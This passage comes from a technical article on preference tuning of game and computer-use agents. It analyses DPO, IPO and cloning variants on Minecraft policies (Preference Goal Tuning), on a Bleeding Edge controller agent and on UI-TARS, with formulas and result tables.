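where $a$ is the shared key press and $s^w$ and $s^l$ are the two slightly different views. The difference is zero only if tuning has changed the log-probability of pressing forward by the same amount in both.

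Training raises the probability of the forward key in one view and lowers it in the other. If the network responds to both views alike, the two updates nearly cancel. It may instead learn to tell the recordings apart by an irrelevant detail, such as the exact position of the pillar or a cloud. A log-probability difference of 0.01 per step adds 1 to the margin over 100 steps, as much as making the one turn that mattered 2.7 times as likely. The policy can then reduce the preference loss without learning anything about the turn.

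Starting both attempts from the same saved game fixes this until the first action that differs, provided the game is deterministic and the policy has the same memory of earlier frames. With key presses, the two attempts may share dozens of actions. Two sampled continuous actions almost never match exactly, so attempts with continuous controls usually diverge at the first step. Developers could also leave the early steps out of the loss, but they would have to decide where the meaningful difference begins, and a mistake may occur well before its effects are visible.

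### What each remedy costs

The losses above give very different results for the joystick pair, in which 0.52 is preferred to 0.50. The values below come from the loss formulas, not from experiments. The last two rows add a behaviour-cloning term to DPO.

| Loss | Where the mean goes | Change in log-density of 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | No limit; 1.76 at a scaled margin of 1 | −307.5 |
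| SquaredPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | No limit; about 0.60 at a scaled margin of 1 | −1.3 |
| IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | 1.14 | −75.6 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 0.90 | −28.9 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 0.54 | −0.06 |
| DPO + cloning, weight 0.01 | 0.62 | −1.8 |
| DPO + cloning, weight 0.1 | 0.53 | 0 |

**Adding a cloning term**, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(a_w \mid s)$ with weight $\lambda$, to the loss pulls the mean back towards the preferred action, more strongly the further the mean has moved from it. This is simple and works well in the example. But with a weight of 1, the mean settles at 0.521, almost exactly where cloning alone would put it, so the dispreferred action has hardly any influence. Like all cloning, the term also copies the preferred attempt's mistakes. In the refusal experiment, adding a cloning term stopped the refusal rate from falling but raised it less than filtering did.

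**Setting a target for the margin.** Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, observe that if one option always wins, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward. DPO then drives the losing option's probability to zero, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. Most datasets contain a single label per pair, so even a preference that 80% of raters share can look like a certainty. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the DPO loss with

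$$\left(m_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of regularization, as $\beta$ does in DPO. Once the margin reaches $1/(2\tau)$, the pair stops pushing, and any further growth raises the loss. With two options that start out equally likely and $\tau = 1$, the winner ends up with a probability of 62%, compared with 100% under DPO. Their experiments covered only problems with three or four possible actions, though the results on Pythia-410M also favour IPO over DPO.

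A bounded margin can still produce a large movement. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target margin is 5, which moves the joystick's mean to 1.14, past its limit. Stopping at 0.52 would require $\tau = 6.25$, but that setting would move the mean by only 0.001 for the wide pair of 0.60 and 0.40. A single target therefore cannot suit both close and distant pairs, and developers would have to scale it to the gap between the two actions.

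Dropping close pairs leaves the loss function unchanged and worked best in the refusal experiment, but it discarded 95% of the labels there. Labels for robot attempts cost more because someone has to run the robot. Close pairs may also contain exactly what developers want to teach, such as moving a gripper 2 mm to the left before it closes. The choice of similarity measure matters too, because edit distance did poorly on text. CHES needs only one pass of the model over the data, but Razin and colleagues did not test its link to displacement in motor policies.

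A rater or an automatic check can compare outcomes instead of actions, such as whether the character reached the door or the cup stayed upright. This gives clearer labels, but DPO still uses them to train on the likelihoods of the actions. If a grasp at 0.52 succeeds and one at 0.50 slips, the margin is $8(\mu - 0.51)$, as before, and the mean can overshoot just as far. Avoiding the overshoot requires a reward for the outcome and reinforcement learning on fresh attempts. When the mean drifts to 0.60 and the grasps start to fail, the reward drops and training pushes the mean back. Developers then need a reliable way to score outcomes and enough time on the game or robot to collect new attempts, neither of which DPO needs.

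## Preference Goal Tuning: DPO on Minecraft policies

VPT's developers tested a KL penalty but used no preference data. In *Optimizing Latent Goal by Learning from Trajectory Preference*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to two later Minecraft policies that choose key presses and mouse movements in VPT's format. Their method, Preference Goal Tuning (PGT), freezes the policy's weights and adjusts only the 512 numbers that describe the task. They also ran DPO on all the weights and compared both versions with plain cloning of good attempts, so their study is one of the more direct tests of what preference pairs add for keyboard and mouse actions.

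### Two policies that take a goal

The two policies, GROOT and STEVE-1, receive screen images and a goal embedding, a list of numbers that represents a task. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained GROOT's encoder to turn a gameplay video into a goal embedding, and its policy to reproduce the video's actions from that embedding. To make GROOT chop trees, a user supplies a short clip of somebody chopping trees. Training included a KL term on the distribution of goal embeddings, but this term doesn't compare actions with those of a reference policy.

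Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) made STEVE-1 by fine-tuning VPT for about \$60 in compute. Its goals are embeddings from MineCLIP, a separate model that matches Minecraft videos with text. The network transforms this embedding and adds it to its image features before predicting an action.

Both policies use VPT's two-headed action space, so DPO can use exact log-probabilities.

GROOT was quite sensitive to the choice of reference video. Cai and colleagues suspected that its embeddings didn't fully match what people meant by their videos, and suggested aligning the embeddings with human preferences. Three of GROOT's authors later worked on PGT.

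### DPO on 512 numbers

PGT starts from a prompt that a person has chosen, which the policy's encoder turns into an embedding $g_{\text{ref}}$. The policy attempts the task many times with this embedding, and the game's reward or a human rater sorts the attempts. The published settings list 500 attempts per task, of which training uses the 150 best and the 150 worst. A later version of the paper uses 180 of each. PGT pairs good and bad attempts at random and minimizes

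$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_g(\tau^w) - \beta\,\ell_g(\tau^l)\big)\big], \qquad \ell_g(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

Here $\ell_g$ is an attempt's log-ratio, and $\tau^w$ and $\tau^l$ are the good and bad attempts in a pair. This is the trajectory version of DPO, except that training changes only $g$. The reference policy is the same network with the original embedding. Gradients pass back through the frozen network to the 512 numbers in $g$.

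The derivation assumes that some embedding $g^*$ reproduces the ideal policy, which is the reference policy reweighted by reward. No embedding of 512 numbers may be able to do this. In that case, DPO finds the embedding that best fits the preference labels, which need not be the one with the best balance of reward and KL. But tuning only the embedding probably prevents some damage. GROOT was trained on embeddings drawn at random from around each video's average, so small changes to an embedding should still produce sensible play.

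Random pairing can also break DPO's requirement that paired trajectories share a start. In the later version of the paper, each task has three starting scenarios, and a random pair can mix two of them.

Guidance can also make the policy that plays differ from the one in the loss. STEVE-1 uses it to exaggerate the effect of the goal:

$$\text{scores} = (1+\lambda) f(o, g) - \lambda f(o),$$

where $f$ gives the action scores before conversion to probabilities and $o$ is what the policy has observed. Cai and colleagues put STEVE-1's $\lambda$ at about 6.5. At that setting, a change in $g$ that shifts the unguided log-odds between two actions by 0.1 shifts the log-odds in play by 0.75. PGT's loss is written without guidance, so with guidance switched on, behaviour can change several times as much as the margin suggests.

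### Cloning good attempts compared with DPO

Zhao and colleagues first tried cloning only the attempts that went well, but the results were disappointing. They used twice as many good attempts for cloning as for Preference Goal Tuning, so that both methods had the same amount of data. The table gives GROOT's results. Obsidian and pumpkin scores are success rates, while wood and mining scores are average game rewards, because GROOT almost always gets at least some reward in those two tasks.

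| Task | Untuned | Cloning, embedding | DPO, embedding | Cloning, all weights | DPO, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.62 | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| Mine obsidian | 42.0% | 18.2% | 57.2% | 15.0% | 62.2% |
| Explore by mining | 4.91 | 4.76 | 6.58 | 4.80 | 6.00 |
| Use a tool on a pumpkin | 48.3% | 45.4% | 57.8% | 48.6% | 58.4% |

DPO beat cloning in all eight comparisons. The later version of the paper reports 1,000 test runs for each untuned policy and 500 for each tuned one. If the same numbers apply here, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 2 points. DPO's gains on obsidian and pumpkins are much larger than that, but the 5-point gap between tuning the embedding and tuning all the weights on obsidian could be chance. The standard error doesn't include variation between training runs.

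Cloning made little difference except on obsidian, where it more than halved the success rate. That is odd, because the attempts came from the policy itself. Let $S$ be the set of successful attempts. Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log \frac{P_g(S)}{P_{g_{\text{ref}}}(S)} \geq \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{g_{\text{ref}}}(\cdot \mid S)}\left[\log \frac{p_g(\tau)}{p_{g_{\text{ref}}}(\tau)}\right].$$

The right-hand side is the average log-ratio of the policy's own successes. It starts at zero and cloning increases it, so with unlimited data cloning should never lower the success rate. Some assumption must therefore have failed. About 300 attempts may have been too few, or the learning rate may have been too high. Cai and colleagues may also have used guidance, as they did to improve GROOT on a different obsidian task, and the inequality holds only if the loss and the game use the same probabilities.

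Zhao and colleagues credit DPO's advantage to the bad attempts, from which the policy learns what to avoid. Another possible explanation is that DPO nearly stops changing the policy after a small shift, while cloning continues until it fits the recordings as closely as it can. At PGT's $\beta$ of 0.6, a pair's weight in the gradient falls to 1% once the margin reaches $\log 99 / 0.6 = 7.7$. If each attempt lasts 600 actions, or 30 seconds, as in GROOT's own evaluation, that margin spread evenly over the pair's 1,200 actions is a change of only 0.6% in the probability of each. Stopping the cloning runs early would help to separate the two explanations.

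### What the 72% average contains

The main test covered 17 tasks, nearly all from Minecraft SkillForge, a benchmark that Cai and colleagues built for GROOT. Zhao and colleagues left out tasks that the policies always or never completed, and tasks without a usable game reward, such as building. PGT improved GROOT's scores by an average of 72.0% and STEVE-1's by 81.6%, relative to their untuned scores. Selected success rates show how much the results varied.

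| Task | GROOT | STEVE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collect dirt | 27.0% → 62.8% | 16.3% → 36.4% |
| Collect seagrass | 20.2% → 20.8% | 4.2% → 21.8% |
| Craft a crafting table | 5.4% → 14.6% | 4.0% → 9.6% |
| Use flint | 1.2% → 7.4% | 73.6% → 76.6% |
| Hunt | 31.2% → 39.8% | 2.9% → 1.0% |
| Combat | 31.7% → 36.6% | 0% → 0% |

Relative gains exaggerate improvements from a low base. GROOT's success rate with flint rose by only 6.2 percentage points, but that is a relative gain of 517%. GROOT's average relative gain is 72% across all 17 tasks and 44% without flint. The median gain is 34% for GROOT and 30% for STEVE-1. STEVE-1's average leaves out the two tasks where it never succeeded before or after tuning. On the 14 tasks scored by success rate, GROOT gained an average of 9.7 percentage points, which is still a useful improvement from tuning 512 numbers.

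STEVE-1's result on hunting suggests that the method can struggle when successes are rare. At a success rate of 2.9%, 500 attempts contain about 15 successes, so a set of 150 "best" attempts would consist mostly of failures. GROOT improved on flint from an even lower starting point, so scarce successes don't always prevent improvement, but if every attempt fails, there are no successes to use as preferred examples. When GROOT couldn't complete a task with a trident, Zhao and colleagues recorded 20 human attempts and used behavior cloning to tune the embedding on them. GROOT then succeeded a few times, which suggests that the frozen policy already had some of the skill but that no available video had elicited it.

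### Changed environments

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the tuned embeddings still worked when they changed the starting location, the surrounding landscape, the tools or the position of objects. In the hunting task, for example, they replaced an iron sword with a diamond axe. The average gain was 73.8% for GROOT, about the same as in the original environments, but fell to 36.9% for STEVE-1.

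DPO on the embedding beat DPO on all of GROOT's weights by 13.4% on average in these changed environments. The table below adds two alternatives. One trains all the weights on six tasks together. The other, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, here with 393,000 parameters in total.

| Task | Untuned | All weights, one task | All weights, six tasks | LoRA | Embedding |
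|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 3.88 | 4.04 | 4.30 | 4.09 | 4.22 |
| Use a stonecutter | 20.0% | 21.2% | 18.6% | 19.8% | 23.4% |
| Explore by mining | 3.90 | 4.77 | 4.70 | 5.17 | 5.38 |
| Hunt | 20.8% | 21.0% | 31.4% | 24.6% | 21.6% |
| Use a tool on a pumpkin | 16.6% | 22.2% | 22.8% | 19.6% | 25.8% |
| Mine obsidian | 4.2% | 6.0% | 10.2% | 10.6% | 8.2% |

Tuning the embedding did better than single-task training of all the weights. Each gap in success rate is small and could be chance, but the embedding was ahead on all six tasks. In the training environments, by contrast, tuning all the weights did much better with the stonecutter, succeeding 62.2% of the time against 44.6% for the embedding. This fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation that a network with tens of millions of trainable weights memorizes features of the few places it has seen.

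Training all the weights on six tasks together removes much of the embedding's advantage. That version beat the embedding on three of the six tasks in changed environments, including hunting by almost 10 points. How narrow the data is may therefore matter more than how many weights are trained. LoRA also beat the embedding on hunting and obsidian.

Using a separate embedding for each task also means that learning one task cannot damage another. In the experiment meant to show this benefit, however, DPO on all the weights caused little forgetting. Zhao and colleagues trained GROOT this way on obsidian, pumpkins, crafting tables and climbing in turn. After all four, it still mined obsidian in 61.2% of attempts in the training environments, compared with 62.2% when trained on obsidian alone. Tuning all the weights had a different weakness on the third task, crafting tables, where GROOT ended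 with a success rate of 7.2%, about half the 14.6% that a tuned embedding achieved.

### Beta, repeated rounds and other losses

Zhao and colleagues chose $\beta = 0.6$ after trying several values on the wood collection task with GROOT, and used it for every other Minecraft task. Scores were similar for all values of 0.2 and above. PGT therefore needed no special tuning of $\beta$ for long sequences of key presses, at least for this task and when training only an embedding.

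The later version of the paper also applies PGT to OpenVLA, the robot policy with 256 bins per dimension, on LIBERO tasks. Those experiments used only 10 good and 10 bad attempts per task, a $\beta$ of 0.3, and a learning rate a thousand times smaller than in Minecraft. On one task OpenVLA failed so often that Zhao and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 0.5 to stabilize training. A higher $\beta$ limits how much a few unrepresentative attempts can change the policy.

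PGT can also run in rounds. After each round, the policy plays with the tuned embedding, and its new attempts become the training data for the next round. Scores kept improving for up to three rounds. In wood collection, repeated tuning from each of five starting videos led to a higher score than the best video people had selected. The new attempts keep the training data close to the current policy's behavior, which DPO on a fixed dataset cannot guarantee.

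But each round also resets the reference, which loosens the KL penalty. If every round reached the exact optimum for the same reward $r$, three rounds would multiply a trajectory's original probability by

$$\left(e^{r/0.6}\right)^3 = e^{r/0.2},$$

up to normalization. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.6$ then permit as much change as one round at 0.2.

An appendix reports results with DPO replaced by IPO, which sets a target for the margin, or by SLiC-HF, which combines a ranking loss with a cross-entropy term. The results below are for GROOT's embedding in the training environments.

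| Task | Untuned | DPO | IPO | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 3.14 | 3.62 | 3.37 | 3.24 |
| Use a stonecutter | 31.0% | 44.6% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Explore by mining | 4.91 | 6.58 | 5.44 | 6.34 |
| Hunt | 31.2% | 39.8% | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| Use a tool on a pumpkin | 48.3% | 57.8% | 62.2% | 60.6% |
| Mine obsidian | 42.0% | 57.2% | 50.4% | 34.4% |

DPO beat IPO on four tasks and lost on two, and the same happened in changed environments. These results show no sign that DPO needs a limit on its margin, but a limit should matter least for pairs like these, whose outcomes differ so much. SLiC-HF made GROOT worse at obsidian, despite the paper's statement that every variant improved performance. SLiC-HF's cross-entropy term resembles cloning, which also failed on obsidian. Adding a cloning term to DPO corrected the joystick example in the previous section, but these results suggest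 that such a term can hurt performance in a real game.

### Good and bad attempts, but little about style

PGT's preferences come mostly from game scores. An attempt that ends with obsidian counts as good and one without it as bad, and PGT discards the attempts in the middle of the ranking. The two attempts in each pair therefore differ about as much as the policy allows. Results from these pairs show that DPO can raise a keyboard-and-mouse policy's task success, but not whether it would teach the policy to walk smoothly around a pillar instead of scraping along it when both routes reach the door.

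The closest test used human rankings of attempts at climbing, a task in which GROOT has to jump up a hillside step by step. Human labels cost more, so the test used only 40 good and 40 bad attempts. Zhao and colleagues compared the resulting policies using TrueSkill, a system that estimates a player's skill and its uncertainty from rankings.

| Policy | Training environments | Changed environments |
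|---|---|---|
| Untuned GROOT | 24.8 ± 0.89 | 25.1 ± 1.19 |
| DPO on all weights | 25.4 ± 0.91 | 25.0 ± 1.18 |
| DPO on the embedding | 26.0 ± 0.91 | 26.0 ± 1.23 |

The tuned embedding ranks first in both columns, but the differences are small. If the uncertainties are independent standard deviations, there is about a 17% chance that the tuned embedding is no better than the untuned one in the training environments, and about a 30% chance in the changed ones. Zhao and colleagues also say they have low confidence in this ranking. Even climbing is only partly a matter of style, since a rater can see how far up the hill the character got.

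### Pairs that begin at the same moment

Other keyboard-and-mouse agents for Minecraft have used different training methods. Li and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for JARVIS-VLA, while *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent with 1,800 mouse bins trained by reinforcement learning. In *HiSTEVE 1.0*, Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) combined reinforcement learning with a loss similar to DPO's to train an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. The model outputs keyboard and mouse actions as tokens 20 times a second.

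After imitation learning, the agent remained less reliable in menus, where a small cursor error can ruin a sequence of steps. Tang and colleagues ran several attempts from the same starting point. Their main reinforcement learning algorithm gives each attempt a single score, so it penalizes every action in a failed attempt, including the correct ones before the mistake. PGT has the same weakness because its loss sums over whole attempts.

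HiSTEVE therefore also trains on shorter pairs. The developers look for a successful and a failed attempt that reached matching situations, preferably from the same start, with the same inventory, menu, cursor position and stage of the task. They then apply the DPO-style loss only to the segments where the two attempts diverge. For example, if both attempts pick up a plank correctly but one drops it in the wrong slot, the loss covers the two drops and excludes the earlier actions. Matching the situations approximates the shared start that DPO assumes, and excluding the earlier actions prevents the policy from lowering the loss through irrelevant differences in the opening. Finding these matches requires access to the game's internal state, which a team working from screen recordings wouldn't have.

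Using segments also avoids differences in length, since PGT's formula sums over the same number of steps $T$ for both attempts. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that standard preference optimization suits phone-operating agents poorly because the trajectories in a pair can differ in both length and structure.

Tang and colleagues mix in replayed gameplay and add a KL(policy, reference) penalty to protect skills outside menus. The finished agent scored 85.0% on one set of short Minecraft tasks, 20 points above the strongest competitor, and 37.4% on another, where its lead was 0.6 points. Those scores also reflect a new network design and extra training on Minecraft knowledge, so they don't measure what the DPO-style loss contributed.

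## Bleeding Edge: a game controller agent tuned with a reward model

Console players steer with joysticks, which have continuous positions, instead of a mouse. At Microsoft Research, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, 2024) trained a controller agent for Bleeding Edge, a team game for the Xbox One. They copied the stages of RLHF: behavior cloning, fine-tuning on selected examples, training a reward model on preferences, and reinforcement learning. They did not try DPO, but how their agent got stuck shows what DPO needs from a reference policy.

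Each match begins on a small island. A player starts at one of four points and runs to one of three jumppads, ramps that launch the player onto the main island. A well-played run takes about ten seconds. People use all three jumppads, depending on where their opponents are, and a cloned agent does the same. Jelley and colleagues wanted an agent that always took the left jumppad, or one that always took the right. Neither is inherently better, so this goal is closer to a style preference than mining obsidian is.

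### Twelve buttons and two joysticks

The policy has 103 million parameters. Ten times a second it receives a 128 by 128 pixel image and picks an action, using the last 32 images, or about three seconds of play. The left joystick moves the character and the right one turns the camera. Jelley and colleagues split each joystick into a horizontal and a vertical axis and divided each axis into 11 bins. With 12 buttons, that makes 16 separate choices and

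$$2^{12} \times 11^4 = 59{,}969{,}536$$

possible actions. The network scores all 16 choices at once, so an action's log-probability is a sum of 16 terms, which DPO or a KL penalty could use directly. But it treats the two axes of a joystick as independent, so, as with VPT's independent buttons, the policy can blend "left" and "straight ahead" into a diagonal that no player chose. The damage is probably limited to moments of real choice, because after a second or two the recent images show which way the character is already heading.

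### From 56% to nearly 100%

The recordings came from 8,788 matches and contain 9,875 hours of individual play. As in VPT, the developers removed every action with no input. They tested the cloned agent in 1,000 episodes, always with the character Ninja.

| Stage | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 9,875 hours of play | Reaches any jumppad in 56% of episodes |
| Fine-tuning | 300 successful runs, 100 per jumppad | Reaches any jumppad in 89% |
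| Preference tuning | Up to 499,500 comparisons, then 9,600 new episodes | Reaches the chosen jumppad in nearly 100% |

The last row uses a different measure from the first two. Preference tuning roughly tripled how often the agent took the left jumppad, the target behaviour, to a little over 30% of episodes.

A random agent never reaches a jumppad, so 56% is a useful start. Jelley and colleagues attribute the failures to differences between the recordings and the test. The recordings include thirteen characters, and a recorded player arrives at the starting point after an opening animation, while the test agent begins with an empty memory. The 300 fine-tuning runs all used Ninja and stopped at the jumppad.

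An agent trained only on those 300 runs missed all the jumppads about 20% of the time, compared with about 10% for the agent first trained by cloning on the 9,875 hours. When the agent without the earlier training overshot a jumppad, it kept running into the wall behind, because none of the 300 runs showed that view. The agent with the earlier training often turned round and tried again.

### A reward model from about fifteen attempts

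The fine-tuned agent then played 2,400 episodes, 1,000 for training and 1,400 for testing. A rule replaced human raters in ranking the episodes. Those that reached the chosen jumppad ranked above those that reached another, which ranked above those that reached none. Within each group, faster episodes ranked higher. Comparing every training episode with every other gives $1{,}000 \times 999 / 2 = 499{,}500$ pairs.

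The reward model reuses the fine-tuned policy's network. For each moment of an attempt, the frozen network produces 1,024 numbers, and a small trainable network turns the whole series into one reward. Jelley and colleagues trained the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. After training on about 100 comparisons, it ranked over 90% of unseen pairs correctly. A version that replaced the policy's network with a fixed random transformation of the images did worse at every dataset size, so features learned for imitation also help predict preferences.

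The smallest reward models learned from about a hundred comparisons. Fifteen episodes make 105 pairs, so this required only about fifteen episodes of at most ten seconds each. Jelley and colleagues estimate that the labelling would take a person less than an hour.

The task is also easy to judge. If the agent had used the three jumppads equally often, about 45% of pairs would contain two attempts from the same group, which the rule ranks by speed alone. The developers filled out short attempts with black images, so the reward model could probably measure speed from the number of black images. A style such as "don't scrape along the pillar" can't be measured that way and might need many more labels.

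### REINFORCE, with a head start from cloning

For the last stage, Jelley and colleagues chose REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. The agent plays a batch of 16 episodes, the reward model scores each one, and the update follows

$$\frac{1}{16} \sum_{i=1}^{16} \hat{r}(\tau_i) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}).$$

Every action in an episode gets the same credit, as in the trajectory version of DPO. But this update raises the probability of the agent's actions in proportion to the episode's reward, without comparing the episode to a second attempt.

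That makes the zero point of the reward important, but the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't set one. It depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward leaves it unchanged. If all rewards were near −5, each REINFORCE update would push down the probability of every episode in the batch, good ones almost as much as bad ones. The push shared by all episodes averages out over very many of them, but in a batch of 16 it is mostly noise. Jelley and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards so that the worst training attempt scored 0 and the best scored 1, a step they call crucial and often overlooked. DPO doesn't need this step because it also depends only on differences.

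Training took 600 updates, or 9,600 episodes, which is about a day of play because the game runs in real time. To shorten this, the developers added a step before REINFORCE in which they ranked the training attempts by the reward model's predictions and trained the agent to imitate the top 20%. This "preference fine-tuning" improved the later reinforcement learning with every reward model they tried, including the smallest, for which the top 20% was three of fifteen attempts.

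Cloning the best attempts is a natural alternative to DPO. Both can work from a fixed set of attempts, and their targets are related. Perfect cloning of successes reproduces the reference policy restricted to successful attempts. DPO's target is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, which approaches the same restricted policy as $\beta$ shrinks if success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0. In practice, though, cloning leaves out the other 80% of attempts and, unlike DPO, has no term that makes bad behaviour less likely.

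Cloning helped here, but in the Minecraft experiments with Preference Goal Tuning it did little or made things worse. One plausible reason is that a run to the left jumppad differs from other runs in almost every joystick movement, so the agent learns the difference by copying good runs, whereas a successful attempt at mining obsidian may differ from a failed one in only a few actions. The two studies also measured different things. Jelley and colleagues report that cloning alone shifted the agent towards the chosen jumppad without fully getting it there, and most of their evidence concerns the agent's performance after further reinforcement learning.

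### Why the KL penalty seemed unnecessary

Jelley and colleagues also tried a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned policy and found it unnecessary. They think this is because they trained only the "last layer", which limits how far the policy can drift. The "last layer" here is the small network after the transformer, with roughly 1.1 million weights, or about 1% of the total.

This is probably part of the answer, but freezing the other 99% doesn't cap the KL divergence. If the reference gives a joystick bin a probability of 0.3, changing a single weight in the output layer can add 5 to that bin's score, which raises the probability to 0.98. Freezing instead protects the network's visual processing, which all of its skills share.

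The left jumppad also required little drift from the reference. If the reference takes it 30% of the time, an agent that always takes it must have a KL(policy, reference) of at least $\log(1/0.3) = 1.2$ nats over the whole episode, or 0.012 nats per action if the episode has 100 actions. A KL penalty has little drift to prevent when the reference already produces the desired behaviour and training only has to make it more frequent.

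The test could not have detected much forgetting either. Episodes ended at the jumppad, so an agent that had lost its ability to fight would have scored just as well. VPT's agent needed its KL penalty to keep skills that it would use only later in the episode, and this task requires no such skills. The result therefore supports leaving out the penalty for short tasks with a mostly frozen network, but provides little evidence about tuning an agent for a full match. If the agent starts to exploit errors in the reward model, Jelley and colleagues recommend regularizing towards the original policy or collecting new preferences.

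### The jumppad that the agent rarely reached

Without the extra cloning step, the agent reached the right jumppad only about 40% of the time after a day of training, though it should have been as easy to reach as the left one. Jelley and colleagues checked where the fine-tuned policy's successful runs had started. Successful runs to the left jumppad came fairly evenly from all four starting points. Of those to the right jumppad, 84% came from a single point, and only 1% came from the two points on the right-hand side.

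If 30% of all attempts reached the right jumppad, the agent's chance of reaching it was about 59% from the left-hand starts and 0.6% from the right-hand ones. A batch of 16 episodes contains about eight right-hand starts, so a success from that side would appear on average once in 21 batches. If training had perfected the left-hand starts but never fixed the others, the overall rate would have levelled off at 50%, not far above the observed 40%.

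The selected runs probably caused the gap. Taking 100 per jumppad balances the destinations, but not the twelve combinations of starting point and destination. When Jelley and colleagues tuned the original cloned agent instead, left and right improved more evenly, but training was slower and ended at a lower success rate. An agent trained only on the 300 runs also learned to go right better than the main agent, though these results varied a lot between runs. The higher success rate came with less varied behaviour, and Jelley and colleagues warn that each stage of the process can make a policy more specialized and brittle.

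DPO would face the same gap, and the reweighting formula shows how $\beta$ interacts with it. Suppose raters choose the right jumppad 95% of the time, which is a reward lead of 3, and all other outcomes are equally good. The ideal tuned policy would then go right this often:

| | From the left-hand starts | From the right-hand starts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 59% | 0.6% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 97% | 11% |
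| $\beta = 0.6$ | 99.5% | 47% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Tuning with the same preference and the same $\beta$ can therefore produce the preferred behavior from one side and barely move the agent toward it from the other. An average over all episodes hides this difference. Lowering $\beta$ appears to solve the problem only because the formula assumes unlimited data.

With the actual 1,000 training attempts, about 500 would start on the right, and three of those would reach the right jumppad. DPO needs pairs of attempts that share a start. In about 750 such pairs, the preferred attempt would be a run to the right jumppad, but it would always be one of the same three runs, so the policy could lower the loss by memorizing those runs. These pairs would make up just over 1% of the pairs from the right-hand starts. In all the others, both attempts miss the right jumppad, and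 the preferred attempt is the one that reached another jumppad or got there sooner, so nearly all the labels from that side would train the agent to run to the wrong jumppad faster.

Mixing starting points provides more successes but violates DPO's requirement of a shared start. It also still adds no example of reaching the right jumppad from the right-hand side.

Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because each success makes the next one more likely and so produces new data, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset can't collect any more. With the extra cloning step, the agent did learn to reach the right jumppad reliably within the same training budget. The cloned runs must have come almost entirely from the left-hand starts, so the policy presumably applied some of what it learned there to the other side, and reinforcement learning then improved it further. DPO might generalize in the same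 way, but nobody has tested it on this agent.

Before training with DPO, a team could check for this problem by counting how often the reference model produces the preferred behaviour from each kind of start. If it almost never does, a few demonstrations from that start are likely to help more than additional comparisons. Sampling actions at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely actions more common, can also add variety. Jelley and colleagues mention this option but judged that the default temperature gave enough variety.

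### Human preferences and later work

A rule produced all the labels, so the study shows that the method works with consistent preferences but does not test how it handles human disagreement and mistakes. The developers could also have used the rule directly as a reward. For human raters, they suggest grading five attempts together on a five-point scale, which gives up to ten comparisons. They calculate that this provides four times as much information per attempt as judging pairs, but some of the ten comparisons follow from the others. A full ranking of five attempts carries at most $\log_2 120 = 6.9$ bits, so the gain is nearer to 2.8 times.

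The thesis *Human-Guided Phasic Policy Gradient in Minecraft* did use human preferences. It fine-tuned a Minecraft foundation model, probably VPT, with reinforcement learning on rewards from a network that predicts human choices. It reports significant improvements on complex tasks. Like the Bleeding Edge study, it did not use DPO.

Jelley and colleagues named DPO as a promising direction for further work because it could reduce or remove the need to run the game during training. In December 2025, they revised the study into a position paper arguing that developers should train agents the way they train language models. The abstract presents the Bleeding Edge agent as a proof of concept and doesn't mention DPO, and there appears to be no separate follow-up.

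*Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by adapting high-scoring game agents to human preferences when data on human behaviour is scarce. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) addresses another part by sampling alternative trajectories from the policy itself to compare in preference tuning. Verma, Kulur and colleagues report over 60% fewer safety violations and catastrophic failures in continuous control tasks, while maintaining the original reward. Sampling from the policy keeps the comparisons close to its existing behaviour, but the Bleeding Edge agent would rarely have produced a run to the right jumppad from the right-hand side.

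## UI-TARS: DPO on clicks and keystrokes written as text

The Minecraft and Bleeding Edge agents choose 10 or 20 actions a second. An agent that books flights or edits spreadsheets can work far more slowly, because most office software waits for the next click. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye et al., 2025) presents such an agent, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It takes only screenshots as input and writes its clicks and keystrokes as text, and its training ended with a DPO stage.

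### A click as a line of text

UI-TARS is a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2-VL, a vision-language model. At each step it receives the instruction, the last few screenshots and its own earlier output. It writes a short "thought" followed by one action, such as Click(500, 300). It can also drag between two points, scroll, press a hotkey, type a string, wait, declare the task finished or ask the user to take over, for example at a login page.

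VPT moves a cursor across a menu in many small steps. UI-TARS writes the destination as text and ordinary software puts the pointer there, so the likelihood doesn't include the path. UI-TARS also makes far fewer decisions. Its successor, UI-TARS-2, takes about 4 seconds for each round of screenshot, thought and action, or about 150 decisions in ten minutes, compared with VPT's 12,000. Most of UI-TARS-2's decisions visibly change the screen, for example by opening a menu or closing a tab, so a person can usually identify the step that went wrong.

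This setup is close to DPO's original setting, because the policy is a language model and its output is a short text whose likelihood can be computed exactly. But here a computer executes the text, and the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

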